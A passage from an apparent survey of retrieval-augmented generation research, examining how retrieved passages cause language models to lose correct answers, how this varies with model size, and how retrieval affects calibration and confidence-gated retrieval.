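The easiest improvement is to repeat the closed-book test. If a question counts as known only when the model gets it right five times out of five, a question it answers correctly 40% of the time qualifies only 1% of the time, and the chance loss in the worked example drops from 17% to 0.6%. Greedy decoding gives the same answer to the same prompt, so the wording has to vary slightly between runs. The measured loss then covers only questions the model answers reliably. A study could include the less reliable ones too by comparing accuracy with the passages to accuracy in fresh closed-book runs, instead of to an assumed score of 100%.

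A neutral-text condition shows how much of the remaining loss is due to what the passages say. The neutral text should match the real passages in length and position and come with the same instruction. Mahadi and colleagues included such a condition, but most retrieval studies don't.

Comparisons between models need a shared set of questions. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) gives the reason in a formula, derived for tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. When a study keeps only correct answers, the rate it measures differs from the rate for all answers by

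covariance of correctness and response to the intervention ÷ share of answers that are correct.

If secure answers are both more likely to be correct and harder to dislodge, the size of this bias depends on how much each model knows. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) addresses this by comparing eight models only on questions that all of them answered correctly at first, and counting how many each model keeps over repeated presentations. This gives every model the same questions, but it doesn't equalise how securely the models know the answers or how sensitive those answers are to added text. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the questions that made-up words affected in one model had no correlation with those affected in another.

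People should check a sample of the scoring against human labels. Zhou and colleagues did this for 450 answers and found that their program agreed with the labels 94.2% of the time. The sample should include answers from both conditions, with separate error rates for each. A program that wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers in both conditions hardly changes the loss rate, but one that rejects 2% of the short closed-book answers and 15% of the longer ones with passages creates an apparent loss of about 13%, even if the model gives up no correct answers.

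## Whether larger models keep more of their correct answers

Losing correct answers when text is added could be a weakness of small models or something that models of every size do. Studies that compare sizes seem to contradict each other, partly because they test different things. A study may test whether larger models lose a smaller share of the answers they know (the loss rate), lose fewer answers in total (the harm rate), or gain less from retrieval (the net effect).

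A large model can lose a smaller share of its correct answers than a small model and still lose more answers in total. Suppose that without retrieved text, a small model answers 300 of 1,000 questions correctly and a large one answers 700. If adding the text makes the small model lose 30% of its correct answers and the large one 20%, the small model loses 90 and the large one loses 140. If the text also lets each model correctly answer a quarter of the questions it originally missed, the small model gains 175 answers, for a net gain of 85. The large one gains 75, for a net loss of 65.

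### Edited passages

Zhou and colleagues provide the best evidence that larger models keep more of their correct answers. They edited passages to support a wrong answer, and the table gives the average misleading rates on TriviaQA for their three groups of systems.

| | Strict | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| Seven large models, run on their developers' servers | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% |
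| Four search agents trained with reinforcement learning | 48.0% | 37.6% |

Under Strict, every large model adopted the edited answer less often than every small model. The highest rate among the large models was 29.8% of known questions, for HY4-Preview, and the lowest among the small models was 33.5%, for Qwen3-8B. Switching from Strict to Soft, which lets models rely on their own knowledge, cut the average rate by more than half for the large models and by a third for the small ones. The large models also had the lower average on the other question sets.

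Each model's rate covers only the questions it answered correctly without retrieved text, so the large models were probably tested on harder questions. Of the 1,000 English medical questions, the large models answered an average of 878 correctly without retrieved text, and the small models answered 591.

The large models were much harder to mislead on any one question they knew, but they knew many more questions, which offset most of this advantage in the total under Strict. Multiplying each model's misleading rate by the number of questions it knew gives the total switched to the wrong answer under Strict, about 210 of the 1,000 medical questions for the large models and 237 for the small ones. Under Soft, the totals were about 97 and 138.

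The groups also differ in more than size, since the large models are newer and their developers trained them differently. Two small models suggest that training can matter. On the English medical questions, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B had similar misleading rates under Strict, at 41.7% and 38.4%. On the Chinese ones, Llama answered only 412 correctly without retrieved text and its misleading rate rose to 48.9%, while Qwen answered 689 correctly and its rate fell to 35.6%. The two exams have different questions, so this is only suggestive, but familiarity with a subject seems to help a model keep its correct answers even when size stays the same.

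Zhou and colleagues grouped the search agents by how they were trained, not by size, so the agents' high rates are not evidence for or against an effect of size. Training them to answer from search results may have made them rely more on documents, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect.

### Ordinary search results

Dong and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison by giving two models from the same family the same questions and search results. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B when they received five Wikipedia passages.

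| | TriviaQA, 8B | TriviaQA, 32B | Natural Questions, 8B | Natural Questions, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book accuracy | 54.1% | 68.2% | 23.7% | 34.8% |
| Loss rate | 24% | 23% | 35% | 36% |
| Harm rate | 13.2% | 15.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% |
| Unknown questions rescued | 32% | 29% | 22% | 19% |
| Net effect, in points | +1.4 | −6.6 | +8.6 | −0.2 |

Quadrupling the number of parameters left the loss rate almost unchanged. The larger model lost more answers in total and gained less from retrieval, mostly because it answered more questions correctly without retrieval. If the 8B model had kept its own loss and rescue rates on TriviaQA but answered 68.2% of the questions correctly without retrieval, retrieval would have lowered its accuracy by 6.5 points, almost exactly the 32B model's drop. On Natural Questions, the same calculation gives a gain of 2.1 points, so the 32B model's lower rescue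 rate also played a part there.

A single passage hurt the larger model even more. Its accuracy fell by 11.2 points on TriviaQA and 5.8 on Natural Questions, while the 8B model's accuracy fell by 2.0 on TriviaQA and rose by 4.1 on Natural Questions. Someone who tested this search system with the 8B model and then upgraded to the 32B model would have to reconsider whether to use retrieval at all. The upgrade would still be worthwhile, since the larger model was more accurate both with five passages and with none.

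Size may still offer some protection despite the equal loss rates, because the 32B model correctly answered about 280 more TriviaQA questions without retrieved text than the 8B model did. If the 32B model got right everything the 8B model did, and then lost half of the extra answers when text was added, it would have lost only 16% of the shared answers, compared with the 8B model's 24%, and the published totals are consistent with this.

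The scoring rule also complicates the comparison. Qwen3-32B wrote longer answers when it had passages, which the study's lenient rule accepted but F1 penalises. Under F1, its TriviaQA score fell from 0.589 to 0.477 with retrieval, while the 8B model's rose from 0.540 to 0.559. Some of the larger model's drop comes from its longer answers, but retrieval lowered its TriviaQA score under both rules.

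An earlier set of runs included a 1.7B version of Qwen3. All three sizes answered 591 TriviaQA questions with up to five passages from each question's own pool. (The pools differed slightly from those described earlier, where the 8B model's loss rate was 7%.)

| | 1.7B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book accuracy | 27.1% | 57.0% | 69.2% |
| Loss rate | 14% | 10% | 9% |
| Harm rate | 3.9% | 5.6% | 6.1% |
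| Unknown questions rescued | 60% | 63% | 61% |
| Net effect, in points | +40.1 | +21.7 | +12.7 |

Here the loss rate fell with size, but the smallest model lost only about 23 of its 160 known answers, so the difference between 14% and 9% could be chance. On smaller samples of Natural Questions with pools, the order was reversed, with the 32B model losing 14% and the 8B model 11%. The other two measures changed much more clearly with size, as the harm rate rose and the net gain shrank by two-thirds.

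The 1.7B model did use good passages, which is surprising given Pandey's claim that small models can't use what they retrieve. With those passages, it answered 60% of the questions it had missed without them, about the same share as the 32B model. The questions the 32B model missed were probably harder, so it may still be the better reader.

### A benchmark that counts all questions

In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models, from a 1B Llama to GPT-4o, on 1,500 questions. They varied the search method, the number of Wikipedia passages (5 to 100) and the order of the passages. One of their measures, the no-degradation rate, is the share of cases in which the answer with passages is at least as good as the answer without them. Because they scored each answer as right or wrong, this rate equals 100% minus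 the harm rate.

All eleven models scored above 80%, so retrieval spoiled fewer than a fifth of each model's answers. The scores showed no consistent trend with size. Llama-3.1-8B scored higher than the 70B version, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the larger model knowing more and so having more answers to lose. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the 70B model was more likely to lose any given answer it knew.

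It does show that adding passages can make a large model less accurate. Mistral Large, with 123 billion parameters, was more accurate than OpenAI's o3-mini without passages but less accurate with them. Its own accuracy fell when passages were added, as it lost its correct closed-book answer on about 14% of the questions.

### GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B

Yigit-Sert compared one large and one small model on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. Each prompt contained three passages. She found clean passages by searching Wikipedia with BM25, using the question and its correct answer together as the query. For misleading ones, she had Llama-3.1-8B write confident, encyclopedic explanations that subtly contradicted the correct answer. Two mixed conditions had one or two misleading passages among the three. She instructed the models to choose the most reliable information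 if the passages conflicted, and judged the answers by hand.

In one case, the model's answer for the number of neurons in the human brain changed from about 86 billion without passages to 97 billion with misleading passages.

| Misleading passages | GPT-4o, loss rate | Llama-3.1-8B, loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% (28 of 74) | 41.7% (20 of 48) |
| One of three | 41.9% (31 of 74) | 47.9% (23 of 48) |
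| Two of three | 45.9% (34 of 74) | 58.3% (28 of 48) |
| All three | 56.8% (42 of 74) | 56.3% (27 of 48) |

The counts in brackets are calculated from the published rates. The text gives 49 as the number of questions Llama answered correctly without retrieved text, but all four of its rates are consistent with a count of 48 and none with 49.

Yigit-Sert concludes that GPT-4o is more resilient than Llama, but the gaps between the models are too small to support this. They amount to about two, three and six of Llama's 48 questions, and there is no gap with three misleading passages. The largest gap, 12 points, has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. Her significance tests show that the mix of passages affected each model's accuracy, but they do not show that the two models differed. GPT-4o also lost more answers in total in every condition. Compared with the clean condition, three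 misleading passages raised GPT-4o's loss rate by 19 points and Llama's by 15.

The losses with clean passages are oddly high, at around 40% for both models, whereas Dong and colleagues' 8B model lost about 10% or less on TriviaQA with good passages. Yigit-Sert suggests that some of the clean passages were noisy or incomplete, since an automatic search selected them. A passage about a common misconception may also repeat it.

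Her confidence labels suggest another possible reason. She scored the wording of each answer 0 if it was hedged, 1 if neutral and 2 if assertive. Wrong answers given one misleading passage averaged 1.17 points higher than wrong answers given clean passages in GPT-4o, and 0.87 higher in Llama. With three misleading passages, the differences were 1.61 and 1.59. Since the maximum score is 2, wrong answers given clean passages averaged at most about 0.4, so at least roughly six in ten were labeled hedged. Many of the errors with clean passages may therefore have been vague answers that didn't state the fact, while misleading passages led to assertive false answers. The labels describe only wording, and they come from one study of a few dozen errors per model.

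### Plausible and absurd contradictions

A frontier model can give up its answer even when prompted to use its own knowledge. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) took questions with more than one documented answer, such as what caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, and found which answer each model consistently gave. They then added a passage supporting that answer, another documented answer, or an absurd one (for Phobos, a dance party).

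Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and rely on what it knew. It chose its own answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer and 71.8% when the passage was absurd, but only 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it. They report that GPT-5.2's performance fell more than that of any of the five open models they tested, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters.

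This result does not show that size makes models easier to mislead, because each model had its own set of questions, and one that scores near 90% with an agreeing passage has more room to drop. "Correct" here also means the answer the model already held. The other answer came from a real source, so a model that switched failed to follow the instruction but did not necessarily make a factual error. The result does show that instructing a frontier model to keep its answer does not reliably make it do so.

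Sun and colleagues also gave models two conflicting passages at once and scored how well they reported both answers. With plausible contradictions, roughly doubling the model size raised OLMo2's score from 43.3 at 7B to 60.9 at 13B, but Qwen2.5 scored about the same at 7B (60.2) and 14B (59.1). GPT-5.2 scored 59.7.

### Why the studies disagree

Jeripity Venkata argues that studies of conflict between memory and text contradict each other because they put models in three different situations, which he calls regimes.

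- The model sees a document, and nothing in the prompt brings up its own answer. What matters most is how coherent and convincing the document is.
- The model has already given its answer and then sees a document that disagrees. What matters most is how well it knows the fact.
- The prompt says which source to use. This instruction outweighs the other two factors.

Document quality can explain why some early studies found that models stuck to their learned answers and others found that they followed the document. The models that Longpre and colleagues tested reportedly kept their learned answer in about 47% of cases, while those in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2024) followed the document in about 96%. Longpre and colleagues swapped names in the documents, so the rest of the text still fit the original name. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* used fluent passages written to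 support the wrong answer.

The table shows how often each of his five large models followed a false statement in three versions of the prompt. (The last column covers 100 questions and the others about 450.)

| | Statement alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
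| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

The ranking of the models changes with the kind of prompt. DeepSeek V3 was the least likely to follow the statement after giving its own answer and the most likely when told to use its own knowledge. Gemini almost always followed it in the first case and rarely in the second. A comparison between model sizes could also depend on the kind of prompt, but the experiment doesn't test that directly because none of the five models is small.

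Once the models had given their own answers, they followed the false statement less often when the subject was well known. GPT-5.5 followed it on 94.6% of the most obscure subjects and 71.0% of the most famous ones, and Llama did so on 84.6% and 53.8%. Size could therefore protect answers, because a larger model will usually have learned a given fact more securely. This also fits the Chinese medical results, in which the model that knew more was harder to mislead at the same size.

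The framework doesn't fully explain these results, though. GPT-5.5 followed the false statement only 6.1% of the time when told to use its own knowledge, but in *Task Matters*, GPT-5.2 kept its own answer only a third of the time under a similar instruction. The models differed, but so did the text contradicting them. GPT-5.5 was given a single sentence with a randomly drawn name and a warning that the sentence might be wrong, while GPT-5.2 was given a passage supporting a documented answer. The quality of the document seems to matter even when the instruction is explicit.

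This suggests how to reconcile the two main results on size. A model that knows the subject well has reason to reject an edited passage, because the passage makes a false claim. An ordinary search result that doesn't answer the question may contain nothing false. In the airbag example, the passage about the 1987 Porsche is accurate, so knowing more about cars gives a model no reason to doubt it. The error is treating it as an answer to the question. Greater knowledge might therefore protect against false passages much more than against distracting ones. Nobody has tested this on the same models.

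### A test that would settle it

The experiment needs one model family in many sizes, the same passages for every size, and a set of questions that every model answers correctly without passages. Part of it requires no new model runs, because Dong and colleagues have released their results for each question. Anyone could take the TriviaQA questions that both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B answered correctly closed-book and compare how many each model got wrong when given Wikipedia passages. If the 32B model lost about 16% of them, then larger size does help a model keep its correct answers, and the overall loss rates obscured the effect. A loss of about 24% would mean that size doesn't help, at least between those two models.

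Adding the 1.7B model would take one new run with the Wikipedia passages. Without retrieved text, it answered 27% of the earlier TriviaQA sample correctly, so 2,000 questions should yield roughly 500 that all three model sizes answer correctly. That is enough to measure differences in loss rate to within about 5 points. The prompts should include false passages as well as distracting ones, to test the explanation above.

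One drawback of a shared set is that the questions a 1.7B model can answer are mostly about famous subjects. A large model may recall those answers so reliably that it loses almost none of them, yet still lose many answers to obscure questions that only it can answer. The repeated closed-book tests described earlier would measure how reliably each model recalls each answer, so models could be compared on questions they answer equally reliably. If the larger model's advantage disappeared, it would come from better recall of the facts. If it remained, the larger model would also be better at evaluating passages.

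## How retrieved passages change a model's confidence

Losing a correct answer does less damage if the model's confidence also falls, because a user or a program can then catch the error. Yigit-Sert's labels suggested that misleading passages instead make wrong answers sound more assertive. Other studies measured confidence directly and found that the effect depends on what the passages contain and on the method of measurement.

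### What each measure picks up

The probability a model gives to the tokens of its answer partly reflects how well it learned the fact in training. When retrieved passages are added, the probability also reflects how easily the model can copy the answer from the prompt. Suppose a passage on Iberian folk music leads a model to answer "Spain" to the question about fado, with a probability of 0.9. That probability may accurately measure how strongly the passage points to Spain, but it is weak evidence of where fado comes from.

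Agreement, the share of repeated samples that give the most common answer, has the same weakness. Every sample depends on the same passages, so sixteen answers of "Spain" are not sixteen independent pieces of evidence. Low agreement is more informative because it can mean that the passages support different answers.

The third measure is a confidence level that the model writes, such as "80%". The model can write this number after comparing the passages, so the number could in principle reflect a contradiction between them. Whether it does depends on the model's training.

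Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, separate two things that a single confidence figure mixes up. A claim is *faithful* if the passages support it, and a faithful claim can still be false. They calculate

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true if faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true if unfaithful).

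Suppose there is a 90% chance that the passages support an answer, and that answers are true 40% of the time when supported and 70% when not. The chance that this answer is true is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 43%. For unsupported claims in long answers, Fadeeva and colleagues calculate the probability the model assigns to the same words without the passages. Doing this for "Spain" would show how much of the 0.9 came from the passage.

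*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) sets out five rules for how uncertainty should change when passages are added. If the answer stays the same, uncertainty should fall when the passages support it, rise when they contradict it, and stay about the same when they are unrelated. If the answer changes, uncertainty should fall when a wrong answer becomes right and rise when a right answer becomes wrong.

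None of the existing methods tested satisfied all five rules, and most of the time the methods broke three of them. Uncertainty mostly fell when a correct answer turned into a wrong one, so a rise in confidence after retrieval is not good evidence that the passages helped. The rules assume that the passages are accurate. If a passage is misleading, the second rule lowers confidence in a correct answer that the model has kept.

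### Mixing helpful and unhelpful passages

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, varied the mix of passages given to two models of about 7 billion parameters, a Llama model tested in English and a Qwen model tested in Chinese. The questions came from RGB, a dataset designed for testing RAG. The unhelpful passages did not contain the answer but ranked highly in a search, which made them hard to dismiss.

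They measured calibration with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. A wrong answer at 90% confidence scores 0.81, a correct one at the same confidence scores 0.01, and a model that always gives 50% scores 0.25. The table covers confidence measured by agreement among 16 samples and by one of four prompts that asked the model to state a number.

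| Passages in the prompt | English, agreement | English, stated | Chinese, agreement | Chinese, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.445 | 0.250 | 0.477 |
| 10 unhelpful | 0.192 | 0.139 | 0.261 | 0.441 |
| 1 helpful, 9 unhelpful | 0.026 | 0.208 | 0.078 | 0.119 |
| 5 helpful, 5 unhelpful | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.150 | 0.242 |
| 1 helpful, 19 unhelpful | 0.028 | 0.042 | 0.075 | 0.124 |

Calibration, by the agreement measure, got worse when no passage was helpful and much better when one was. Increasing the number of unhelpful passages from nine to nineteen made almost no difference, so having a helpful passage mattered far more than the amount of other text.

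Adding ten unhelpful passages improved the scores for stated confidence with all four prompts in both languages, though some of the gains were tiny. Unhelpful passages therefore damaged calibration when it was measured by agreement in English, but not when it was measured by stated confidence. In Chinese, the agreement score rose by only 0.011.

These scores leave out refusals, which matters because the unhelpful passages made the Qwen model refuse much more often. When Zhou, Huang and colleagues included refusals, its score rose from 0.245 with no passages to 0.325 with ten unhelpful ones, and fell to 0.079 when one of the ten was helpful. Among questions the model could usually answer on its own, it refused none and got 21.7% wrong without passages, but refused 35.5% and got half wrong with ten unhelpful ones.

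The direction of the error also depended on the passages. With only unhelpful passages, the models were strongly overconfident. With one helpful passage, they were usually underconfident (right more often than their confidence implied), except on questions they could not answer without retrieved text. Underconfidence is the less harmful error here, but a user who discards every answer with confidence below 90% would lose some correct ones.

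Training a model to refuse did not reliably make its confidence more accurate. R-tuning, for example, teaches a model to decline questions it cannot answer without retrieved passages. With ten unhelpful passages, it raised the share of answerable questions that the Qwen model refused from 35.5% to 67.8% and raised the Brier score (lower is better) to 0.408. Training on correct answers alongside a mix of helpful and unhelpful passages eliminated the refusals and lowered the score to 0.189. It also raised the share of correct responses, counting appropriate refusals as correct, from 29% to 43%. When one passage was helpful, however, that share fell from 86% to 82%.

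### Contradictory passages and stated confidence

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, studied stated confidence in more detail. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two reasoning models (7 and 8 billion parameters) that DeepSeek distilled from its larger R1 model. The questions came from Natural Questions, HotpotQA, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps) and Bamboogle (a small set of questions that combine two facts). When given three passages from an ordinary search, every model had an average expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.4.

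That is very poor, but the same models did even worse without retrieval. With a simple prompt, Llama's ECE was 0.538 closed-book, 0.455 with passages from BM25 and 0.472 with passages from Contriever, a neural retriever. The other three models also improved with retrieval. This agrees with the stated-confidence results above, though part of the improvement may have come simply from retrieval raising accuracy towards a confidence that was already too high.

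To find out which kinds of passages caused the overconfidence, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write misleading, on-topic and unrelated passages. They gave each model a gold passage alone or with two of these. The table shows Llama's results averaged over the four datasets. When the gold passage appeared with others, the results are also averaged over its three possible positions.

| Passages | ECE | AUROC |
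|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 0.093 | 0.684 |
| Gold and two unrelated | 0.163 | 0.549 |
| Gold and two on-topic | 0.142 | 0.580 |
| Gold and two misleading | 0.492 | 0.504 |
| Unrelated only | 0.273 | 0.738 |
| On-topic only | 0.258 | 0.690 |
| Misleading only | 0.777 | 0.416 |

Contradictory passages did by far the most damage. Average confidence stayed close to its level with the gold passage alone, even though accuracy fell. When all the passages were misleading, the AUROC was below 0.5, so correct answers tended to have lower confidence than wrong ones. Selecting the most confident answers would then be worse than selecting at random.

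Liu and colleagues also report that unhelpful passages raised average confidence when they appeared beside a gold one. Unrelated passages raised the ECE by 7 points in Llama and by about 1 point in the 8B DeepSeek model, much less than misleading ones, which raised it by about 40 and 38 points. The margin of error on the larger datasets was about 3.5 points, so the DeepSeek result for unrelated passages could be due to chance.

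### Rules and training for noisy passages

NOVA sets three rules for how a model should treat unreliable passages.

- When the passages include a misleading one, the answer and confidence should be about the same as they would be closed-book.
- Unrelated passages should change neither the answer nor the confidence.
- When no passage helps, the model should answer from its own knowledge, with the corresponding confidence.

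The first rule is a compromise. One of the contradictory passages may be right, and the model's own knowledge may be out of date. Liu and colleagues accept these risks because they want to avoid unjustified confidence, not settle every conflict correctly.

The prompt that implements the rules is also narrower than the first rule, because it covers only contradictions between passages. If only one passage states an answer, the model is supposed to use that answer, even though the passage could be misleading. The training examples always pair misleading passages with a gold one, so the model doesn't learn from them how to handle a misleading passage that appears alone.

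To create the fine-tuning examples, the researchers took questions from HotpotQA and generated 96,000 responses from each model, 16 per prompt. Each response had to classify the passages, apply the rules, and give an answer and a confidence. They discarded responses that misjudged the passages, which removed more than half of Llama's usable responses. For each question, they kept the response with the best Brier score, meaning high confidence in a correct answer or low confidence in a wrong one. After further filtering, 1,945 examples remained.

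The table compares a simple prompt, the rules given in the prompt without training, and full NOVA training. Each model received three passages, in mixes like those used for training.

| | ECE, simple | ECE, rules only | ECE, trained | AUROC, simple | AUROC, rules only | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.411 | 0.314 | 0.266 | 0.605 | 0.667 | 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 | 0.323 | 0.264 | 0.730 | 0.697 | 0.768 |
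| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407 | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.657 | 0.615 | 0.679 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437 | 0.388 | 0.344 | 0.654 | 0.571 | 0.723 |

Average ECE fell from 0.405 to 0.296. The published improvement of "10.9%" is this drop in percentage points, and the relative reduction is 27%. The prompt alone achieved about half of the reduction, but it lowered AUROC in three of the four models. Their confidence became less extreme, but it also separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Training improved both measures in all four models.

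The "out-of-domain" gain of 8.0% is also in points, from 0.277 to 0.198, which is a relative reduction of 29%. The label is misleading because what changed was the number of passages, from three to five, on Natural Questions and Bamboogle. Three of the four datasets in the main test were already new to the models, since all the training questions came from HotpotQA. The results with real search are a more useful test of whether the method generalises, and there ECE fell by 14.6 points with BM25 and 19.1 with Contriever.

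An average expected calibration error of about 0.3 is still poor. Training raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points in three models but lowered it by about 5 points in Llama.

### Better confidence and the same wrong answer

One NOVA example uses the question of which planet the alien Kang from *The Simpsons* comes from. The gold passage gives Rigel VII, and two misleading passages name other planets. The untrained Llama answered with one of the wrong planets at 80% confidence. After training, it identified the contradiction, relied on its own knowledge and answered "Xenon Prime" at 10%. The answer was still wrong, but a user who saw the 10% would know to check it.

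Many calibration methods change only the confidence and never the answer. *Temperature scaling* divides the model's raw scores by a number, *T*, before converting them into probabilities. Suppose that after reading the passage on Iberian music, the model gives "Spain" a raw score of 3 and "Portugal" a raw score of 1, and that these are the only candidates. Then

probability of "Spain" = exp(3 ÷ *T*) ÷ [exp(3 ÷ *T*) + exp(1 ÷ *T*)].

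| *T* | "Spain" | "Portugal" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 2 | 73% | 27% |
| 4 | 62% | 38% |

A higher temperature brings the two probabilities closer to 50%, but "Spain" stays more probable than "Portugal". If the model always picks the more probable answer, temperature scaling cannot recover the correct answer it gave up. For questions with two candidates, scaling also keeps the model's answers in the same order of confidence, so AUROC does not change.

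Retrieval creates a further problem for temperature scaling. Suppose answers at 88% confidence are right 97% of the time when a passage helps and 40% of the time when none does. Setting *T* to 2 would lower confidence to 73% in both groups, which is closer to the second group's accuracy but farther from the first's. No single temperature can correct both errors. An operator could fit a separate temperature for each group, but would first need to know whether the passages help.

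Better calibration can still help a user decide which answers to check and help a program determine when to decline to answer. It can change the final answer only if the system has an alternative, such as a separate answer generated without the retrieved text.

### Weak matches and self-assessment

Nguyen (2026), in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, tested whether retrieved text could help a model judge, before answering, whether it would be correct. Nguyen asked the model "Are you confident you can answer this question correctly?" and used the probability of "YES" relative to "NO" as its confidence. The test used 931 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, and a database of 995 entries from the same source.

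| Text shown to Qwen2.5-7B | AUROC | Questions with added text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.562 | 0% |
| Strong matches only (similarity of at least 0.70) | 0.599 | 31% |
| Weaker matches too (at least 0.60) | 0.511 | 83% |

Retrieved passages that strongly matched the question slightly improved the model's self-assessment, but including weaker matches left it barely better than guessing. Nguyen attributes this to passages that were only loosely related to the question. Telling the model that the search had found nothing relevant pushed it towards "NO" even when it could have answered correctly.

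The solution was to use the same prompt when the search found no strong match as when there was no search. This enforces NOVA's rule about unrelated text without training, as long as the similarity score can identify that text.

The evidence for the gain is limited. The gain reached 0.069 in Llama-3.1-8B, but there was none on TriviaQA, where the database was so small that only 2.6% of questions had a strong match. The paper's main results also list 0.562 for Qwen with strong matches, the same figure that the table above gives for no text. Nguyen chose the threshold of 0.70 by looking at examples during development, so it may not suit another database.

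Even the better self-assessment was a weak signal. The average log-probability of the tokens in Qwen's answer had an AUROC of 0.714 on the same benchmark, but it could be computed only after the model had written the answer. The similarity score had an AUROC of only 0.426 because questions in harder subjects tended to have closer matches in the database, so a close match is not a sign that the model will answer correctly.

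### Asking where an answer came from

*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can report if an answer came from a passage or from their own knowledge. The study used four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, with simple facts and one-sentence documents. The researchers instructed the models to use a relevant document even if it contradicted their own knowledge. After answering, the models had to reply "context" or "knowledge".

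When asked for the capital of France, a model was expected to answer "Tokyo" and report "context" as its source if the document said the capital was Tokyo. If the document was about another country, the model was expected to answer "Paris" and report "knowledge". Both the answer and the report were as expected in 92% to 100% of runs, except when the smallest model read an irrelevant fact. In that case the rate was 81% to 82%, mainly because the model sometimes refused to answer.

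The models did not produce these reports by checking the document again. As a model reads and writes, it stores numbers for each token and uses them to process later tokens. Afendulev and colleagues kept the stored numbers for the question and answer, but removed or replaced those for the document before asking about the source. None of the four models changed any of its reports, even though they could quote the replacement document.

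The researchers then took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the stored numbers for the question and answer from one run to the other. Now every report matched the run the numbers came from. The reports therefore depend on information left over from producing the answer and are more than guesses based on the visible text. But this doesn't establish that they identify the true source. When the document and the model's memory both supply "Paris", a report of "context" might mean that the model used the document or only that the document contained the answer.

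A correct report also doesn't guarantee that the answer is true, as the "Tokyo" example shows. At best, the user learns from it that they should check the passage. The experiments used documents that either stated an answer to the question or were clearly about something else. They did not test accurate but distracting passages, like the one about the 1987 Porsche.

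## Using confidence to decide when to retrieve

A confidence gate keeps or discards a model's closed-book answer based on how confident the model was before it saw any retrieved text. It needs no training and can recover some of the correct answers lost when retrieved text is added, though far fewer than a perfect gate would.

### The gate, step by step

1. The model answers the question with no passages in the prompt.
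2. A program computes a confidence score for that answer.
3. If the score is at or above a threshold, the system returns the answer.
4. Otherwise the system retrieves passages, runs the model again with them in the prompt, and returns the second answer.

Dong and colleagues use the *length-normalised log-probability* as the score. This is the average logarithm of the token probabilities, or equivalently the logarithm of the geometric mean described earlier. To set the threshold, they try 41 values on development questions with known answers, then apply the one that gives the highest accuracy unchanged to new questions.

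*When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of the gate, which asked the model to say whether it was certain. Vicuna-7B said it was uncertain on only 3% of Natural Questions queries, although it got 74% of the queries wrong. Warning LLaMA2-7B that it would be punished for false certainty raised its share of uncertain answers from 17% to 69% but lowered its accuracy from 30% to 23%. A numerical score avoids this problem because the operator can move the threshold without changing the prompt.

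Confidence can also be measured before the model finishes its answer. In *Retrieval as a Decision*, Wang, Wei and Ling (2025) had Qwen2.5-7B write a 20-token draft, measured the gap between the raw scores of the two most probable tokens at each step, and used those gaps to decide whether to retrieve. Always retrieving lowered the model's accuracy on all three sets of short factual questions, and using the gaps to decide worked better than either always or never retrieving.

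| Qwen2.5-7B | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Gate | Share of questions with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 57.6% | 62.2% | 34% |
| PopQA | 20.0% | 14.6% | 23.0% | 12% |
| Natural Questions | 38.8% | 37.4% | 39.6% | 30% |

These gains are small, and the table shows selected thresholds from a larger sweep. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 questions per dataset, so the gain on Natural Questions would be four questions.

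### Why only the order of the scores matters

If an operator tunes the threshold and then recalibrates the scores with an increasing function *f*, the best threshold changes from *t* to *f*(*t*). The same questions stay above it, because a score *s* is at least *t* exactly when *f*(*s*) is at least *f*(*t*).

Dong and colleagues confirmed this with a calibrator that cut the expected calibration error of Qwen3-8B's closed-book confidence on TriviaQA from 0.334 to 0.061. The gate's decisions were identical before and after calibration in all 50 combinations of setting and score that they checked.

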